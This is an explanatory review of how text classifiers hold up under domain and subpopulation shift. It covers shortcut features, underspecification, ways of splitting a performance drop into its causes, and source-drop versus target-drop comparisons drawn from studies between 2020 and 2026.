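# Robustness of text classifiers to new domains and new subpopulations: what controlled training data shows

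## What domain shift and subpopulation shift are, and why in-domain accuracy can hide them

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. Companies and researchers use classifiers to mark product reviews as positive or negative, to flag toxic comments, or to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier is a statistical model, and training adjusts the numbers inside it so that its predictions match, as often as possible, the labels people gave to a set of examples. Because this procedure minimises the average error over those examples, researchers call it empirical risk minimisation, or standard training.

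Since the late 2010s, developers have trained most text classifiers in two stages. In pretraining, they train a large neural network on a large amount of unlabelled text, for instance by hiding words and adjusting the network until it predicts them well. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller labelled dataset for a specific task. BERT, a network that Google released in 2018, made this method common, and much of the research on robustness uses BERT or related models. Developers can now also ask a large language model for a label without fine-tuning it.

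Before training, developers set aside a random part of the labelled data, then score the finished classifier on it. This is the held-out test, and the share of correct answers is the in-domain accuracy. The test assumes that future text will resemble the held-out text. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) states this formally as the assumption that inputs and labels have the same joint distribution in training and in use. If they do, then with enough data the average error on the training set approaches the error on new text, so minimising the training error roughly minimises the error on new text. If they do not, the held-out score can be correct for a kind of text that the classifier's users never meet. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still counts it among the causes of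 unacceptable errors in large pretrained models.

### Two kinds of shift

A domain is a body of data with a common source, topic or style, such as book reviews or telephone transcripts. Domain shift occurs when the test data come from a domain absent from the training data. A subpopulation, or group, is an identifiable part of the data within one task, such as the comments that mention a particular religion. In a subpopulation shift, the task stays the same, but the test data contain groups in different proportions from the training data or include groups that the training data lacked.

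*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describes domain shift and subpopulation shift in one scheme, which treats any dataset as a weighted mixture of smaller distributions. Under domain shift, none of the distributions in the test mixture appeared in training. *WILDS* defines subpopulation shift as a change in the weights alone, so every group in the test mixture also appeared in training. A broader sense of the term includes other researchers' tests on subtypes absent from training, such as new breeds within the class "dog".

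Among the text datasets in WILDS, CivilComments holds 448,000 online comments with toxicity labels, and its groups are comments about particular demographics. In the Amazon dataset, the groups are 2,586 individual reviewers, and the test mixes domain shift and subpopulation shift. The line between the two is blurry, because a group can be so rare in the training data that it might as well be absent. Researchers also use the terms differently. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides natural shifts in text into genres and subpopulations, and it counts restaurant reviews versus film reviews as a subpopulation shift, where many others would call them two domains. In practice, it matters more whether the developer had any examples of the group, since even a few make it possible to at least score the group separately.

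### What an average leaves out

Accuracy on a test set is an average of group accuracies, weighted by how common each group is. If group g makes up a share w_g of the test set and the classifier labels a share a_g of that group correctly, then

A = Σ_g w_g · a_g

Suppose a sentiment classifier is tested on held-out reviews from a source in which 90% concern books and 10% concern kitchen appliances. It is right on 95% of the book reviews but only 60% of the appliance reviews, which is not far above guessing when the two labels are equally common. Its accuracy on the held-out test is 0.90 × 95 + 0.10 × 60 = 91.5%, but on a test set of appliance reviews alone it is 60%. The classifier and its accuracy on each group are the same in both tests, so the results differ only because the proportions of book and appliance reviews differ.

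In a held-out set of 1,000 reviews, this classifier makes 45 errors on the 900 book reviews and 40 on the 100 appliance reviews, so nearly half of its 85 errors come from a tenth of the data.

The weight also limits how much a group can lower the average. If appliance reviews made up 1% of the source, a classifier that got every one of them wrong would still score about 94%. A group with a weight of zero drops out of the sum, so the held-out score carries no information about it. The average is therefore least informative about the groups with the fewest training examples, where one would also expect the classifier to do poorly.

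The obvious remedy is to report each group's accuracy, a_g, separately, or at least the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. This requires group labels and enough examples in each group. A score of 60% on 100 reviews has a standard error of about 5 points. On 10 reviews, the standard error is about 15 points, too large for the score to be of much use.

The formula predicts accuracy under new proportions only if the classifier is fixed and the texts within each group stay as they were. Retraining on a different mixture changes the group accuracies as well as the weights.

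### Equal scores from different rules

A careful developer could have checked the groups in the review example, because they have names. The problem can be harder to detect. Suppose that half of the reviews on a website are positive and half negative, and that the site prints an offer of customer support under most of the negative ones, so that the presence or absence of this line matches the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses the content of the review is right 95% of the time. Another classifier ignores the review and checks only for the line, so it also scores 95%.

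If both classifiers are then used on a site where the line appears at random, its presence matches the label half the time, and the second classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. The first classifier stays at 95% if the language of the reviews is similar. In-domain accuracy did not reveal this difference because it is a single number that was the same for both classifiers.

The same arithmetic applies here as with the book and appliance reviews, except that these groups are unlabeled. If we split the reviews by whether the cue agrees with the true label, the content classifier scores 95% in both groups. The cue classifier scores 100% where the cue agrees and 0% where it doesn't. Since the cue agrees in 95% of reviews, the cue classifier's overall accuracy is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%. If the two groups were weighted equally, its accuracy would be 50%.

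Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Real text datasets contain many shortcuts. Natural language inference, for example, is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictory sentences often just negated the first sentence, so words like "no" and "never" predict the label "contradiction", as Li and colleagues recount, and models trained on such data learn this. A large overlap in wording between the two sentences likewise predicts "entailment", the label for a sentence that follows from the first. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) also lists infrequent tokens as textual shortcuts and mentions attributes such as gender or race that happen to correlate with the label. In *Perturbation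 Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) notes that models given standard training on data with shortcuts still have high average accuracy, but reports 57.3% worst-group accuracy for standard training on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with altered backgrounds.

Why would training produce the cue classifier when the content classifier is just as good? *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two situations. In one, the shortcut carries information that the legitimate features lack. The paper's example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink recorded a doctor's judgement, possibly based on facts not visible in the picture, so the most accurate classifier in-domain had to use it. The paper calls this a structural failure. Every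 well-trained model should then show the same defect.

In the other situation, many classifiers reach nearly the same in-domain accuracy by different rules, and the training procedure has no basis for preferring one of them. Which one it produces depends on arbitrary details such as the random numbers used at the start of training. A training pipeline (the model design, data and training procedure together) is called underspecified if it can return many predictors with similar held-out error. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data.

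The two accounts make different predictions, which D'Amour and colleagues could test. They pretrained BERT five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times on MultiNLI, a large inference dataset. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. They then ran the classifiers on stress tests, which are sets of examples designed to probe one behaviour. One stress test, HANS, uses sentence pairs in which word overlap is no longer correlated with the label. Accuracy varied much more on most of the stress tests than on the standard test. The rank correlation between standard accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so choosing the classifier with the best standard score would have been close to choosing at random for accuracy on HANS. The correlation was higher on tests with spelling errors,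 where it reached about 0.4.

The result was similar on a task where classifiers had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their accuracies were all between 96.0% and 96.5%. D'Amour and colleagues then measured how closely each model's handling of "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in various professions. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was barely related to accuracy, so a model could evidently do the task equally well with a weaker stereotype.

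These models are from 2020, and the spread may be larger or smaller in later ones. The logical point still applies, because it concerns the test rather than the model. A claim about a method or a dataset also needs several training runs, because a result from one run applies only to that run.

Some methods try to predict a drop in accuracy from unlabelled examples of the new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, finds that they fail on subpopulation-shift datasets in which an attribute and the label are strongly correlated. They work on groups without such a correlation, formed from the categories of an image dataset. Shortcuts apparently make a drop hard to predict as well as causing it.

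### Three causes of a drop

If accuracy falls on labelled examples from a new source, the drop may have three causes, which call for different fixes. The new source may contain more of the texts that the classifier already got wrong in the original source, such as sarcastic reviews. It may contain texts with few or no counterparts in the training data, such as reviews that discuss descaling and wattage. Or the relation between input and label may have changed. For example, "predictable" is a complaint in a review of a thriller but praise in a review of an oven. A change in the inputs alone is usually called covariate shift, and a change in the relation between input and label is called concept shift.

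Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a measured drop among these causes. Call the training distribution P and the new one Q. For any input x, let R_P(x) be the classifier's expected error under the old relation between input and label, and R_Q(x) its expected error under the new one. The drop is the average of R_Q over the new inputs minus the average of R_P over the old inputs. One would like to change the inputs and the relation one at a time, but R_P has no meaning for inputs that never occur under P, and likewise for R_Q. So Cai and colleagues introduce a third distribution S, the shared one, which covers only inputs that are reasonably common in both. The drop then splits into three steps:

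E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is exact. The first bracket measures the effect of moving from the old inputs to the shared ones under the old relation, and it is large if the shared inputs are harder than the old inputs are on average. The second measures the effect of changing the relation while keeping the inputs fixed. The third measures the effect of moving from the shared inputs to all the new inputs, and it is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or missing in training.

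S is a construction, so nobody can sample from it directly. Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate which source an input came from, and use its estimates to reweight the real data. With equal amounts of data from each source, a training example gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it came from the new source, and an example from the new source gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it came from the training source. Inputs whose source is obvious therefore count much less than ambiguous ones.

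They tested this on census records, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew the correct diagnosis beforehand. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost to each cause, and the result on the target population after a repair aimed at that cause.

| Shift | Harder inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs | Repair | Target accuracy |
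|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out of the data | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | Add education as an input | 61% to 70% |
| Aged 25 or under to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | Train on people of all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Young people over-represented, to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | Reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

In the first row's example, Maryland's population is better educated, and education affects employment. The records leave out education, so two people with identical records have different chances of a job in the two states, and the relation between the records and employment appears to have changed. Adding education to the records removes most of the problem. Whether a drop in accuracy counts as a changed relation therefore depends on what the input includes. The same is true of text, since the word "predictable" changes its meaning between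 domains but a whole review seldom does.

The two input terms are also less distinct than they appear in the table. In the last row, the unfamiliar-input term is still the largest, even though the training data included people of every age, and plain reweighting worked anyway. Cai and colleagues say that the split between these two terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

A repair can also move the loss from one cause to another. On satellite images, standard training lost 2.82 and 4.62 points to the two input terms and almost nothing to a changed relation. A method that makes the internal features of the two sources similar cut the input terms to 0.25 and 1.49, but the changed-relation term rose to 5.29, so the total drop barely changed.

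Cai and colleagues' method is also hard to apply to text because it needs the two distributions to overlap. If a program can tell appliance reviews from book reviews almost perfectly, the shared distribution contains almost nothing. Other methods face this problem too. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises an earlier, widely used measure of change in the relation between inputs and labels because computing it requires the true labels of inputs outside the observed range, which only synthetic data can supply. Cai and colleagues' method also handles only two distributions at a time and only average error, so it does not decompose a drop in worst-group accuracy.

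*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) takes a related approach to text, applying statistical tests to DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. The tests found evidence that some subgroup, at least 5% of the comments, lost more than 5% in accuracy because the inputs had changed (p = 0.00). They found no evidence of such a loss from a change in the relation between inputs and labels (p = 0.83), though a high p-value does not prove that the relation held steady. The comments in the affected subgroup tended to be more about politics, society, race and identity.

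### Comparing models, and why to control the training data

Comparing two classifiers is harder than assessing one, because the size of a drop depends on the baseline. The drop on a new domain can be measured from the same model's score on its original domain (the source drop) or from the score of a model trained on the new domain (the target drop), and the two can differ a great deal. Models also differ in their original accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new data, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

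Their answer is effective robustness. Across many ordinary models, accuracy on the new data follows in-domain accuracy along a line, once one rescales both with the logit function, ln(x/(1 − x)). Let β(x) be the accuracy on new data that this line gives for a model with in-domain accuracy x. Then

effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − β(in-domain accuracy)

If ordinary models with 80% in-domain accuracy usually reach 70% on the new data, and those with 90% usually reach 80% (invented figures), the first model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 image models and found that most techniques for improving robustness left the models on the line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this didn't always help. One model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line.

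The definition has a weakness when models have different training data, because the choice of in-domain test can change which models look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-domain test, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the test was a held-out part of YFCC. This happened because each group scored lower on the other group's in-domain test, which lowered the accuracy expected of it on new data. When Shi and colleagues controlled for both in-domain scores at once, most of the difference disappeared. In a parallel comparison with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images,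 the apparent advantage of ImageNet models on one new test set shrank from 3.91 points to 0.56.

There is good reason to distrust conclusions drawn from existing datasets. Two review corpora may differ in topic, review length, corpus size, share of positive labels and annotator instructions, all at once. If a classifier trained on one does better on a third source than a classifier trained on the other, any of these differences could be responsible.

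Controlling the training data means choosing what goes into the training set and changing one property of it while holding the model, the training procedure and the test data fixed. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026), for example, varies the label proportions and the input noise separately and always tests on the same unaltered data. Skewed labels lowered performance by less than 0.3 points on average over the range tried, moderate noise lowered it by about 2 points, and stronger noise caused severe failures. In data collected without this control, the two would probably have changed together, and nobody could have told which one caused the harm.

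Accuracy on appliance reviews might be only 60% because the training set has too few of them, because they are harder to classify, or because they were labeled carelessly. Comparing existing classifiers can't separate these causes, but retraining with the share of appliance reviews raised from 10% to 50% comes much closer. If accuracy on them climbs to 90%, scarcity was most of the problem, and if it stays at 60%, something else is wrong. The control is imperfect because, at a fixed total size, every added appliance review replaces a book review. A careful experimenter would also run a version in which the training set grows.

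Controlled experiments are less realistic. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, well-defined shifts allow clean analysis, but they warn that robustness to them may not transfer to shifts in actual use. They cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. In text experiments, pretraining also limits control. An experimenter who fine-tunes only on book reviews controls the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data, which may already have included many reviews of other products, such as ovens.

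## Training on one text domain and testing on another

The simplest way to control the fine-tuning data is to take all of it from one domain and test the classifier on another. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) did this for seven language tasks, each with five or six domains, in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*. They used every domain for both training and testing, so a task with six domains has 30 pairs of different training and test domains. With 21 models and various set-ups, they measured more than 14,000 shifts.

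The sentiment domains are Amazon reviews of appliances, beauty products, books, games and software, plus airline reviews. The natural language inference domains are five genres from MultiNLI: fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine articles, telephone conversations and travel writing. The other five tasks are question answering, aspect-based sentiment analysis and three in which the model writes text, such as a summary or a title.

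Within each task, Calderon and colleagues gave every domain the same number of training examples (10,000 for sentiment, 50,000 for inference) and matched the label proportions. They chose training settings, such as the learning rate, using only data from the training domain. They intended topic to be the main difference between domains, but acknowledge that style and syntax probably change with it.

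### Source drop and target drop

Take a model trained on domain A and tested on domain B, and call its score x. Let a be the same model's score on held-out data from A, and let b be the score on B of a second model that was trained on B. Then

source drop = a − x

target drop = b − x

Subtracting the second line from the first removes x and leaves a − b, so

source drop = target drop + (a − b)

The bracket compares a model trained and tested on A with a model trained and tested on B. If it is positive, the model for B does worse, and B is the harder domain in that sense. This may be because the texts in B are more difficult or because people labelled them less consistently. This part of the source drop would exist even if moving from A to B did not itself hurt performance.

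Calderon and colleagues give an example in which a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on two new domains, B and C. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and one trained on C scores 70 on C and 85 on both A and B.

| Training domain → test domain | a | x | b | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A → C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C → A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
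| C → B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The source drop is 15 points in the first two rows. On B, 10 points come from the difficulty of the domain and 5 from training on a different domain. On C, difficulty accounts for a 20-point drop, but this is partly offset because the transferred model scores 5 points higher than the model trained on C. In the third row, the score rises by 15 points after the move, so a developer would see no problem, yet a model trained on A would score 5 points higher. In the last row, the model trained on C scores higher on B than it does on C, and it also outscores the model trained on B.

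A negative target drop means that a model trained on another domain did better on the target domain than a model trained on the target domain itself. Noise can cause this, but Calderon and colleagues also offer an analogy with mathematics problems. A model trained on graduate problems may do well on elementary ones. Graduate problems may also be so hard that a model trained on them never learns the basics, in which case a model trained on elementary problems does better on the few easy graduate ones.

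The source drop measures how much the held-out score overstates accuracy on the new domain. The target drop measures how much a developer could gain by collecting and labelling training data there. Someone who relies on the classifier in domain C still gets a score of 75, even though C is hard.

If every domain serves equally often as source and as target, a and b have the same average, so the average source drop equals the average target drop. The individual drops can still vary by different amounts. For domains drawn independently at random, a and b also have the same variance, and therefore

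Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 [Cov(b, x) − Cov(a, x)]

Target drops vary less than source drops when the score on a new domain depends more on how hard that domain is than on how well the model did on its source domain. This was true in all seven tasks, but to very different degrees. For fine-tuned inference models, the cross-domain score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the score of a model trained on the target domain and −0.28 with the source score. For sentiment, the two correlations were 0.42 and 0.28, so neither in-domain score predicted the cross-domain score well.

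### How far fine-tuned classifiers fell

The table shows F1 scores for DeBERTa-large, a later and larger relative of BERT. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

| Task | In-domain F1 | Cross-domain F1 | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.2 | 94.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
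| Inference | 90.4 | 88.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 72.0 | 50.2 | 35.5 | 34.5 |
| Question answering | 74.5 | 74.1 | 6.3 | 2.7 |

The 2.1-point loss on sentiment increased the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half, from 3.8 to 5.9 points.

The figure of 50.2 is for aspect-based sentiment analysis, which labels words rather than whole texts. In "the pasta was superb but the waiter ignored us", the model has to mark "pasta" as praised and "waiter" as criticised. A classifier of whole reviews can do well using words like "superb", which mean much the same in a laptop review. The word labeller must also recognise which nouns count as aspects, and restaurant reviews contain few examples of "keyboard" or "battery". It also had only 2,000 training examples per domain. The 22-point loss is real, but these differences make it a poor guide to text classification in general.

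The large drops may also come from differences in how people collected and labelled the data, which Calderon and colleagues wanted to avoid. The inference and question-answering domains each come from a single dataset, in which annotators followed one procedure. But the sentiment task combines Amazon reviews with a separate airline dataset, and the aspect-based task merges collections from different projects. These two tasks have the largest worst-case drops.

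Airline reviews are involved in a third of their 30 sentiment pairs, and in two thirds of the pairs in a smaller comparison of only airline, beauty and book reviews. DeBERTa-large's average drop is 2.1 points in the full comparison and 3.8 in the smaller one, while its worst drops are almost the same. As a rough check, this suggests that moving between kinds of Amazon product lowers performance very little, and that most of the loss comes from moving between products and airlines. The figures do not separate the effect of topic from the effect of changing dataset.

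Larger fine-tuned models tended to have smaller drops, especially on classification. More training data from the source domain raised scores on both the old and the new domain and reduced the worst drops in classification, but barely changed the average drop. Average scores settled after a few passes through the training data, while the lowest cross-domain score kept fluctuating considerably. If a developer stops training when the in-domain score levels off, the lowest cross-domain score therefore depends partly on chance.

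Freezing a language model's embeddings during fine-tuning helped with sentiment. An embedding is the list of numbers into which the model first converts a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning normally adjusts embeddings only for words that appear in the training domain, which may make them inconsistent with those of the rest of the vocabulary. When Calderon and colleagues froze the embeddings of RoBERTa-base, another relative of BERT, its average in-domain score did not change, and its worst target drop fell from 19.2 to 13.0 points. On inference, freezing them barely changed the average scores and made the worst drops slightly larger.

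### When the label proportions differ as well

Real domains rarely have matching label proportions. Calderon and colleagues let the proportions differ only in question answering, so they provide no equivalent result for sentiment or inference. Some questions in the question-answering dataset cannot be answered from the accompanying passage, and the model has to recognise them. These questions made up 20% of every domain in the controlled version, and between 5% and 40% in the version with differing proportions.

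The average drop for RoBERTa-large rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 and its worst target drop from 2.5 to 10.6. Calderon and colleagues' explanation is that unanswerable questions are harder, so the domains now differ more in difficulty, and moves to harder domains cancel out moves to easier ones in the average.

That accounts for the source drop but not for the target drop, which compares two models on the same test set. A more likely cause is that the models learned how often to answer. A model trained on few unanswerable questions will presumably attempt an answer too often in a domain where 40% of questions have none. If so, a classifier trained on data where few comments are toxic could likewise label too few comments toxic on a site where many are, even if the language were identical.

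### Examples in the prompt

Instead of fine-tuning, developers can also put a few labelled examples in a large language model's prompt (few-shot prompting). Calderon and colleagues tested this with models from 2023, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Here, a domain shift means the examples in the prompt come from a different domain than the text to be labelled. Because of cost, they used only three domains per task and 200 test texts per domain. The table compares GPT-4, given four examples, with the best fine-tuned model on the same domains.

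| Task | Model | In-domain F1 | Cross-domain F1 | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Fine-tuned | 95.5 | 91.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Sentiment | GPT-4 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Inference | Fine-tuned | 91.0 | 89.0 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Inference | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | Fine-tuned | 74.4 | 47.2 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | GPT-4 | 51.0 | 47.9 | 28.9 | 6.9 |

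On sentiment, GPT-4 matched the fine-tuned model in-domain and beat it by 3 points across domains. On inference, the fine-tuned model stayed ahead both in-domain and across domains. On aspect-based sentiment, fine-tuning gave a 23-point advantage in-domain but none in a new domain.

In GPT-4's last row, most of the source drop of 28.9 points comes from the difficulty of the target domain. With prompt examples from the test domain, GPT-4 would have scored at most 6.9 points higher on any of these test sets. The source drop alone can therefore make the model look more fragile than it is.

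This evidence alone does not establish that the prompted models are robust. Four examples in a prompt do not change the model's weights, so changing their domain is a much smaller intervention than changing the domain of thousands of training examples. The small target drops show that GPT-4 did not depend much on where its examples came from, but not how it would perform on a kind of text that was rare in its pretraining data, and nobody outside OpenAI could check which kinds were rare. The samples are also small. With 200 texts and a score of about 95%, the standard error is roughly 1.5 points, so the worst target drop of 2.0 points could be noise.

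### Do hard test sets overstate fragility?

Researchers often measure robustness with test sets built or selected to be difficult. Calderon and colleagues argue that this makes classifiers look less robust than they are. A hard test set has a large a − b almost by design, and a researcher who reports only the source drop counts all of that difference as a failure to generalise. In their example, the two moves away from A have an average source drop of 15 points and an average target drop of zero.

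Their measurements support this for some tasks. In inference, where the average loss was small, differences in difficulty explained 83% of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drops and 6% of the variation in their target drops. Part of the 83% is arithmetic, because the difference in difficulty is one of the two terms that make up the source drop. Classifiers lost the most in sentiment and aspect-based sentiment, where differences in difficulty explained 34% and 27% of the variation in source drops.

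Measuring the target drop, the proposed remedy, requires enough labelled data from the new domain to train a second model, which in this benchmark meant between 2,000 and 50,000 examples. A developer with that many examples would normally train on them. A few hundred labelled texts are enough to estimate the source drop, but not the target drop. Many hard test sets have no matching training set.

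RoBERTa-large lost 3.0 points on average when it moved to a new sentiment domain, but its worst target drop was 19.8 points. A company that uses its classifier on only one or two new domains could therefore see a much larger drop than the average over 30 domain pairs. The benchmark's controls also make its shifts milder than most real ones, and Calderon and colleagues expect larger drops when several properties change together.

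Using natural domains to judge whether hard test sets are unfair has a further problem. The people who wrote the MultiNLI sentence pairs followed the same instructions in every genre, so overlapping wording is probably linked to the label "entailment" in all five. A classifier that learns this shortcut from fiction can still use it on travel writing, and so can a model trained on travel writing, which leaves both drops small. HANS is designed to break this link. Such test sets are a poor guide to the average loss in ordinary use, as Calderon and colleagues say, but they can expose a fault that a change of genre leaves hidden.

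### The same pattern in 2020

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, that the loss in accuracy depends heavily on which domains are used for training and testing. They compared BERT and its relatives with older models that had no comparable pretraining. They split restaurant reviews by cuisine into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese. BERT-base's accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +1.2 points when it was tested on a different cuisine from the one it was trained on. A model that only counts words lost 7.6 points when it was trained on reviews of Italian restaurants and tested on reviews of Chinese ones.

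The Amazon reviews task was to predict a rating from one to five stars. BERT-base transferred well between men's, women's and baby clothing but did badly when trained on baby clothing reviews and tested on music reviews, a shift that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as extreme.

Accuracy fell when the type of review changed, even though the subject stayed the same. SST-2 consists of short extracts from professional film reviews, and IMDb of full-length reviews by the public. BERT-base scored 91.9% on SST-2 and 91.8% on IMDb when trained on the same source. It scored 87.5% on IMDb after training on SST-2, and 87.6% on SST-2 after training on IMDb. Because its in-domain accuracy was almost the same on both sources, the source drop and target drop agree, at a little over 4 points in each direction. An older recurrent network trained on IMDb fell from 89.9% on IMDb to 63.7% on SST-2, although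 its in-domain accuracy was only 2 points below BERT's.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found a natural example of unequal difficulty when they trained reading-comprehension models on questions about news articles from either CNN or the *Daily Mail* and counted exactly correct answers. BERT-base trained on CNN scored 53.2% on CNN and 46.7% on the *Daily Mail*, a source drop of 6.5 points. The model trained on the *Daily Mail* scored only 48.2% there, so the target drop was 1.5 points. That model did better on CNN, at 51.8%, but was still 1.4 points below the model trained on CNN. They noticed that the scores varied with the test set and attributed this to difficulty, three years before Calderon and colleagues systematically distinguished source drop from target drop.

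The two studies disagree about whether larger models lose less performance on a new domain. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and the more compact ALBERT did not have smaller gaps. They credited the variety of the pretraining data instead, because RoBERTa, whose pretraining data was much more varied, did better than BERT-large. Calderon and colleagues also tested newer model families and found that drops shrank with size. Their evidence is broader, but neither group varied size while holding everything else about pretraining fixed across families.

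### Measurements from 2026

The most direct recent test on current language models is *What Transfers Under Source Shift?* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Eleven models, including GPT-5-mini and versions of Qwen3.5, sorted passages from company statements about climate change into four categories: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The labelled examples came from corporate reports. The new source was a list of example disclosures, which are shorter and more direct.

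Putting eight randomly chosen labelled examples in the prompt raised F1 by 2.9 points on corporate reports and by 2.3 on the new source. Retrieving the labelled examples whose wording was most similar to the passage being classified raised it by 8.0 points on corporate reports but by only 0.5 on the new source. Fine-tuning, tested on four open models, added 14.1 points on corporate reports and 3.7 on the new source. Definitions of the categories, which contain no examples from either source, helped more on the new source than on corporate reports.

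The methods that adapt most closely to the training source therefore lose most of their benefit elsewhere, much as fine-tuned aspect labellers did in 2023. The source drop alone would not show this loss, because the new source is easier. Without examples, the models scored 58.5 on corporate reports and 64.3 on the new source. With similar examples in the prompt, they scored 66.6 and 64.8. The examples added 8.1 points on corporate reports but only 0.5 on the new source, while the source drop was just 1.8 points.

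When Li and colleagues swapped the two sources, retrieval and fine-tuning still worked better with examples from the same source, so the result isn't specific to corporate reports. But they did not match the label proportions of the two sources. Strategy accounts for 62% of the passages from corporate reports, while the largest category in the other source is risk management, at 31%. The models may have done worse across sources partly because they had learned to favor the answer "strategy".

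For detectors of machine-written text, the direction of a domain shift can matter a lot. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) covers five domains of Chinese text. A detector trained on news averaged 87.5% accuracy on the other four domains, with a low of 86.1%. The same detector trained on questions and answers averaged 79.9%, with a low of 61.8% on legal text. Literature was the hardest domain to transfer to, with an average accuracy of 78.2%, but a detector trained on literature averaged 85.4% on the other domains. A single number for the distance between two domains cannot explain this pattern, because the distance is the same in both directions.

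*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) gives a clear example of a loss that the source drop misses. Detectors trained on COLING, a varied benchmark, scored between 78 and 83 on another benchmark, PAN CLEF. This was about the same as their scores on their own test data, so there was almost no source drop. But detectors trained on PAN CLEF scored over 95 on PAN CLEF, so the target drop was at least 12 points.

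Losses can be much larger when a classifier uses a language model's internal activity instead of text. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers that use the activity of selected neurons in five language models to predict whether an answer is made up. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random made-up answer above a random one that isn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The classifiers therefore lost 78% of their advantage over guessing. The paper gives the loss as about 28%, which is measured from zero.

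#### Shifts in what users ask

The largest of the 2026 studies tests how models answer requests rather than how they assign labels, but its design closely resembles a target drop. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used English prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on prompts and responses from one period, user group or region. They then compared each with a model fine-tuned on data from the period, group or region that supplied the test prompts, using GPT-4o to choose the better response or declare a tie. The study covered 192 shifts between training and test data, with 100 test prompts for each.

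| Shift | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier to later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| One user group to another | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| One region to another | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate is 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum call a large drop in performance. This is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in accuracy. A model that always gave slightly worse answers would lose every comparison, just as one that always gave much worse answers would. For shifts in time, models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, which is fairly close to even, though the loss rate tended to grow with the gap between the training and test periods.

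The other two rows are harder to interpret. MAUVE scores how alike two collections of text are, with values near 1 for similar collections. Random samples of these prompts scored 0.96. By this measure, prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, but the loss rate across user groups was twice as high. The loss rate across regions was almost the same as across user groups, even though prompts from different regions were far less alike.

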